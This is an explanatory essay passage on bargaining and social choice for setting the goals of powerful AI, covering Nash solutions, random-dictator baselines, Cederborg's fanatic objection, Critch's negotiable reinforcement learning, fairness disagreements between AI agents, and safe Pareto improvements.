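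Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that only approximately removes the incentive to lie. It estimates how much each person cares about each feature and takes the median. If three people's weights are 1, 2 and 9, the third can raise the average from 4 to 31 by claiming 90, but the median stays at 2. The system must be able to vary each feature independently, which may be unrealistic if, say, more detailed answers are always longer. The method is also designed to maximize the average reward, not the product, and its guarantee improves as the number of people grows, so it offers little protection with only two or three groups.

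## Bargaining over the goals of powerful AI

People who dislike one health assistant can use another, but they could not switch away from an AI system powerful enough to shape everyone's future. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), David Dalrymple, who works on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, suggested a way to decide what such a system should do. All stakeholders would submit their own specifications for the system and models of how the world works. The developers would then look for a Nash bargaining solution, with a random dictator as the disagreement point.

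Under a random dictator, a lottery picks one person, whose wishes are then followed. Dalrymple's moral reason for his proposal is that plans on this scale should come as close as possible to fair improvements for every citizen. His practical reason is that engineers and governments need to be able to work together without hiding their goals.

### The random dictator as a baseline

Suppose that besides Ann's plan, worth (10, 0), and Ben's plan, worth (0, 4), they find a compromise worth (8, 3). The lottery makes each of them dictator with probability 1/2, and each would choose their own plan, so the baseline is (5, 2).

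| Agreement | Ann's gain | Ben's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise for certain | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 90% compromise, 10% Ann's plan | 3.2 | 0.7 | 2.24 |
| 90% compromise, 10% Ben's plan | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.42 |
| Coin toss between the plans | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Nash solution is the compromise. Without it, (5, 2) would already be Pareto optimal, and the solution would stay there.

This baseline depends on what people want, not on how rich they are or how well they would do if talks failed. It also keeps scale invariance, because multiplying Ben's utilities by 10 multiplies his baseline by 10. It resembles the coin toss to choose a dictator in Moulin's argument for the Nash solution, but Moulin's dictator leaves the other party at the disagreement point, while a dictator in control of a powerful AI could make other people much worse off than that.

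### People who want others to suffer

Thomas Cederborg built an objection on this difference in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is the idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. In the version he criticises, delegates for billions of people negotiate over what the AI will do, and each must act as if a randomly drawn vote will decide. He later raised the same objection in a comment on Dalrymple's list. It runs as follows:

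1. The baseline gives every person a small chance of having their wishes carried out in full.
2. A few people sincerely want others to suffer, for example because they believe that heretics deserve eternal torture. They are not bluffing to get a better deal.
3. A powerful AI could hurt people far more than it could benefit them.
4. Even a small chance that such a fanatic becomes dictator therefore makes the baseline terrible for everyone else.
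5. The fanatics would trade a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one, and their victims would prefer that trade to the baseline.
6. The agreement therefore includes a large chance of the lesser punishment, although almost everyone hates it.

Suppose 99 people want good lives for everybody, and one fanatic wants the other 99 to suffer.

| Outcome | Utility of each of the 99 | Fanatic's utility |
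|---|---|---|
| Good lives for everybody | 1 | 0 |
| Lesser punishment | −5 | 20 |
| Maximum punishment | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Random-dictator baseline | −9.01 | 10 |
| Nash solution | −2.07 | 10.23 |

The fanatic has a 1% chance of becoming dictator. That is worth 10 to her, and it lowers the others' expected utility from 1 to −9.01. Good lives for everybody would leave her below her baseline, so the Nash solution can't select it. If the lesser punishment has probability q and good lives the remaining probability, the product of gains is

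(10.01 − 6q)^99 × (20q − 10)

which is largest when q is about 0.51. One person in a hundred has imposed a 51% chance of punishment on all the others.

The size of the majority does help a little. The 99 would accept the lesser punishment even if it were certain, since −5 is better than −9.01, but their gains enter the product 99 times, which keeps q down. Still, q can't fall below 50%, because the fanatic would then do better with the lottery.

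Eliezer Yudkowsky, who originated CEV, accepted the objection in a note quoted in a comment on Cederborg's post. In his version, 1% of people would create hell for everyone but themselves, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The others' baseline is then 0.99 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. This is slightly worse than getting nothing from the AI, so they would give up everything it could do for them to avoid the lottery. Yudkowsky considered this more than enough reason to reject the random-dictator baseline.

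The argument depends on how common fanatics are and how bad the worst punishment is. One commenter replied to Cederborg that sincere fanatics are rare and that probably nobody would still want eternal torture after careful reflection. If only one person in a million were a fanatic, a punishment of −1,000 would lower everyone else's baseline by 0.001. But a punishment of −10 billion would lower it by 10,000, and nobody knows how bad a punishment a very capable AI could devise. The commenter also suggested that minds designed for welfare might be capable of as much happiness as suffering. With a worst punishment of −1, the 99 people's baseline would be 0.98, and the fanatic would have very little to bargain with.

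Cederborg answered that the rule gives extra influence to whoever most wants to hurt others, in any population. The effect can occur without torture or superintelligence. Another commenter pointed out that it could arise among five people dividing a cake if one of them is a sadist.

### Repairing the baseline

The developers could exclude fanatics, but someone would have to decide who counts as one. The commenter who raised this option noted that exclusions make it harder for people to agree on a goal for the AI, and might even lead them to fight over it.

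Dalrymple replied that he had meant a narrower proposal, in which the random dictator may choose only among Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence. If everyone in the example has utility 0 in such a world, the dictator cannot choose either punishment, because both leave 99 people below 0. The dictator can still choose good lives for everybody, since that leaves the fanatic at 0.

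But suppose the fanatic dislikes seeing heretics live well, so that good lives for everybody are worth −1 to her. That outcome isn't a Pareto improvement either, and no option is left to choose. Cederborg made this point with two imaginary fanatics, Gregg and Jeff, who define heretics differently, so that everybody is a heretic to at least one of them. Each objects to anything that benefits a heretic, so any change that improves someone's life makes Gregg or Jeff worse off by their own standards, and no Pareto improvement exists.

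In his second case, Bob wants half of humanity to suffer, and Dave wants people's lives to go as well as possible on average. If Bob and Dave are the only parties, every Pareto improvement makes life much worse for that half and much better for everyone else.

Dalrymple's restriction still removes the worst danger when the potential victims are themselves parties, because the fanatic can no longer use the threat of mass punishment. But the fanatic can still veto benefits to others, and in a population of billions it takes very few people like Gregg and Jeff to do so.

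Cederborg proposed that the AI ignore any preference about a person unless the preference expresses concern for that person's well-being or that person approves of counting it. The fanatic's wish to punish people would then have no effect on the baseline, but she would keep her influence over everything else.

This fits the common intuition that nobody should gain bargaining power from malice. However, almost any policy affects other people, so someone has to decide which preferences count as being "about" Steve. A victim's wish that her attacker go to prison is a preference about the attacker, and the attacker probably doesn't approve of it. Cederborg acknowledges that the rule leaves many borderline cases. He considers some protection of this kind necessary for a safe design, but not sufficient.

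### Starting from a smaller group

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, looked for a different baseline and rejected two simple candidates. The first gives each person what they could secure if everyone else tried to make things as bad as possible for them, which Kosoy thought an unhealthy place to start. The second is a world without humans. If a single psychopath prefers that world to every other, no alternative is a Pareto improvement on it, so the rule would recommend that nobody exist.

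Her own proposal builds the baseline up from smaller groups:

1. For a group of one, the best outcome is whatever that person most wants.
2. For a larger group, remove one member at a time and find the best outcome for each of the smaller groups that result.
3. A person's baseline is the lowest utility they would get in any of those outcomes.
4. The best outcome for the full group is the Nash solution measured from these baselines.

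Suppose n selfish people each get 1 if they exist and 0 if they don't, and a psychopath loses 1 for every person who exists. Without the psychopath, all n people exist, so the psychopath's baseline is −n. Without one of the selfish people, nobody else has a reason to want that person to exist, so each selfish person's baseline is 0. When everyone exists with probability p, the product of gains is p^n × n(1 − p), which is largest at p = n/(n + 1). With 99 selfish people, each exists with probability 99%. The psychopath gets about a hundredth of what they want, which is much closer to their share of the population than the fanatic's 51%.

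The method has to assign people a utility in worlds where they don't exist. Kosoy suggested avoiding this by keeping everyone in the world and ignoring one person's preferences at a time, but she noted that some baselines could then be worse than death. In Cederborg's case, for example, if the other 98 people don't care about Ann, the best outcome for everyone except Ann lets the fanatic punish her as much as possible. The method also generally requires a solution for every subset of people, and a group of thirty has more than a billion subsets.

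A team built a "moral parliament", in which delegates for different ethical views bargain over a budget, and found that the results were very sensitive to the default, which is what happens if talks fail. The team first let each view spend its own share of the budget by default. Often each view had an option that suited it so well that every compromise left at least one view worse off than the default. Setting the default to a neutral zero made compromises possible, but many delegates would rather have kept their own share.

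One member illustrated the problem with two options. The first worldview cares about suffering everywhere, and the second only about what happens nearby.

| Default | Option A | Product for A | Option B | Product for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | (2, 10) | 20 | (4, 6) | 24 |
| Worst possible outcome | (10,002, 12) | 120,024 | (10,004, 8) | 80,032 |

The first worldview prefers B by 2 units in both rows. Those 2 units double its gain measured from the status quo, but add only 0.02% to its gain measured from the worst outcome. As with Kaneko and Nakamura's origin, a party that considers the default very bad has less influence over the choice among the other outcomes.

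### When the parties expect different things

Even if everyone accepts the same baseline, the parties may disagree about what the AI will encounter. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studied two parties, such as two countries, who build a machine together. Critch proved that both can end up worse off than necessary if they negotiate a weight for each party and have the machine always maximise the weighted sum of their utilities.

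In his example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets utility 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's camera and a 10% chance that it will look green. Bob thinks the reverse. If they agree that Alice gets the whole cake when it looks red and Bob gets it when it looks green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Splitting the cake equally would give them only 20 each.

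No fixed weights can produce this agreement. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake. Outside that range, it always gives the whole cake to the same person. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 two of these choices tie, but however the robot breaks the tie, somebody expects less than 27.

The remedy follows from writing out each party's expected utility. Before the robot sees anything, a Pareto optimal plan maximises some weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities. Alice's expected utility is a sum over possible observations, in which each term is the probability she gives to that observation times the utility she expects after it. Once the robot has made an observation, the part of the total that it can still affect is

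w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the original weights, P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that Alice and Bob gave to the observation, and E₁ and E₂ are the utilities they now expect. If the original weights are equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 9 times Bob's. The machine must therefore use each party's own beliefs to judge what serves that party, and give more weight over time to whoever predicted its observations better.

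Critch's result doesn't determine what the original weights should be. A policy of always serving Alice is Pareto optimal too. The Nash solution can supply these weights, since it also maximises a weighted sum, with each party's weight inversely proportional to its gain. In the cake example, Alice and Bob have equal gains, so their original weights are equal and their bet is the Nash solution.

However, after three independent surprises like the red cake, Alice would have 729 times Bob's weight, and his preferences would barely affect what the machine does. He accepted this risk only because he thought it very unlikely. Mongin's objection about a bridge applies here too, since Alice and Bob agree only because at least one of them is badly mistaken. Critch assumes that they already know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice thinks Bob has information that she lacks, she might do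 better to trade some control over the machine for it.

Critch also lists problems that a full account of such negotiations would have to solve. The agreement must give each party at least what it could get alone, and a country acting alone might build a rival AI. The parties may also overstate how well they would do alone, or misreport their beliefs and utilities.

### When AI agents follow different rules of fairness

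Companies and governments may instead build separate AI systems that bargain with one another. These systems could each follow a defensible rule and still fail to agree. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a repeated game in which two agents each choose B or S. They get (4, 1) if both choose B, (2, 2) if both choose S, and nothing if they choose differently.

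B maximises the sum of utilities, and S is the maximin choice. Tossing a shared coin to choose between them maximises the product, with expected utilities of (3, 1.5) and a product of 4.5. If one developer trains an agent to maximise the sum and another trains one to follow maximin, the first keeps choosing B, the second keeps choosing S, and both get nothing.

Stastny and colleagues also trained agents separately for a more complex game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. Some coins require both players to arrive together. Always collecting these gives the largest total payoff but favours one player. Some agents aimed for the largest total. Others aimed for the total minus a penalty for inequality, which sometimes lets the disadvantaged player take a coin alone. Agents punished partners who seemed to be cheating. A score of 1 means the best possible result under one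 of the two rules, and 0 means cooperation failed.

| First agent's rule | Second agent's rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Total | 0.82 |
| Penalty for inequality | Penalty for inequality | 0.95 |
| Total | Penalty for inequality | 0.12 |
| Penalty for inequality | Total | 0.92 |
| Total | Accepts either | 0.69 |
| Accepts either | Penalty for inequality | 0.91 |

Agents with different rules did very badly under one assignment of roles and well under the other, plausibly because each agent's rule favoured that agent in the first case, while each was willing to give the other more in the second. Agents also sometimes mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it, which caused part of the failure.

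A flexible agent, which switches to its partner's rule when it notices that the rule is acceptable, prevented most of the damage. But an inflexible partner can exploit it, since the flexible agent will adopt the partner's rule. Each developer therefore has a reason to build an inflexible agent, and if all of them do, their agents may fail to agree. These were small games in which the agents knew each other's rewards, so we can't infer from the scores how often modern AI agents would fail. The same problem remains in larger settings, and recommending the Nash solution doesn't remove it unless the other side accepts that rule too.

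### Making failure less costly

Safe Pareto improvements are a partial answer. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes them as changes to how agents bargain that make all of them better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair. The agenda sets out plans of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that wants to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems.

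Suppose Ann and Ben have only their original two plans. Ann insists on a 70% chance of hers, Ben insists on a 60% chance of his, and each has committed to harming the other if they don't agree. Their demands are incompatible, so they end up at (−3, −3). They could instead keep the same demands but agree in advance that neither will harm the other if the demands clash. They would then end up at (0, 0), which is better for both, without having to settle whose demand was reasonable.

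Keeping the same demands is essential. If Ann and Ben used the Nash solution, moving the disagreement point from (−3, −3) to (0, 0) would change the agreement from (7.25, 1.1) to (5, 2). Ann would refuse the change because she would lose 2.25. Safe Pareto improvements avoid this by having the parties bargain as if failure were still as bad as before.

AI systems might be able to make such promises more credibly than people, for example by negotiating through a program whose code the other side can inspect. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that "renegotiate", replacing a wasteful outcome with a better one whenever their original demands clash. Another method is to give an AI a surrogate goal, such as preventing some harmless event, and have it concede to threats against that goal as readily as to threats against its real ones.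 An extortionist can then threaten to cause the harmless event, and nothing valuable is lost if they carry out the threat.

It is often hard to predict which of several equilibria agents will reach. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) shows that even then, assumptions about how the outcomes of two games are related sometimes let one infer that everyone will do better in one game than in the other.

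But the parties may not all agree to an improvement that benefits everyone. If failing to agree does less harm, a party might demand more, so the others will want assurance that it hasn't. The parties might also insist on different improvements, which recreates the original bargaining problem. According to DiGiovanni, the 2024 work shows that agents would each choose to take part under certain assumptions, but it is still unclear how far the result holds when one agent commits first or can't verify what another would have done. Early commitments by AI systems or their developers could also rule out such arrangements later. Even a safe Pareto improvement that works would not produce an agreement between Ann and Ben.

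### Who counts as a party

Anyone missing from the list of parties has no influence of their own on the agreement. Suppose the compromise worth (8, 3) to Ann and Ben would leave Cleo at -5, while either of their own plans would leave her at 0. The Nash solution is still the compromise if Cleo isn't a party, but if she is, giving the compromise any probability would put her below the random-dictator baseline, so the others can't use it.

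People without power are the easiest to leave out of a bargain. A commenter on Cederborg's post argued that states with strong militaries will accept a deal only if it is better for them than acting alone, which leaves weaker parties little room to ask for more. Choosing a dictator at random gives every person the same chance of deciding the outcome, however powerful they are. That makes it a more attractive standard of fairness, but a government that could build a powerful AI by itself might refuse to bargain from that starting point.

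Animals can't negotiate or report what they want, so their interests enter the bargain only if some of the human parties care about them or somebody represents them. A party that cares about wild animals might give up something else to reduce their suffering, but the animals' protection then depends on how many people care and what else those people want. A representative has to choose a zero point for the animals and estimate their utilities, even though animals can't choose between gambles described to them.

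Future people raise a further difficulty because the agreement affects who will exist. If a trillion people will live in the future and each has the same chance of being dictator as each of the about 8 billion people alive today, the present population has less than a 1% chance in total. If future people have no chance, the present population could use up everything future people would need. A social welfare function can include people who cannot consent, but someone still has to decide what utility to assign to a person who might never exist.

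### Combining safety specifications

In 2026, researchers are also working on a narrower version of Dalrymple's first step, in which people say what an AI must not do instead of what they ultimately want. One team plans to use social choice theory to collect and combine stakeholders' views on safety conditions and acceptable levels of risk. It hopes to contribute to a "gatekeeper AI" that would limit the dangers from other AI systems. The team's project description contains no results.

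Agreeing on risk limits may be easier than agreeing on a vision of the future, but the result still depends on the rule for combining people's limits. Suppose Ann would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident and Ben only 1 in a million. The ordinary average of their limits is about 1 in 2,000, close to Ann's, while the geometric mean is about 1 in 32,000. Neither figure is a Nash solution, because the limits don't show how much Ann would lose from a stricter limit or how much Ben would lose from a looser one. Bargaining over the limit would also require a disagreement point, such as not running the system.
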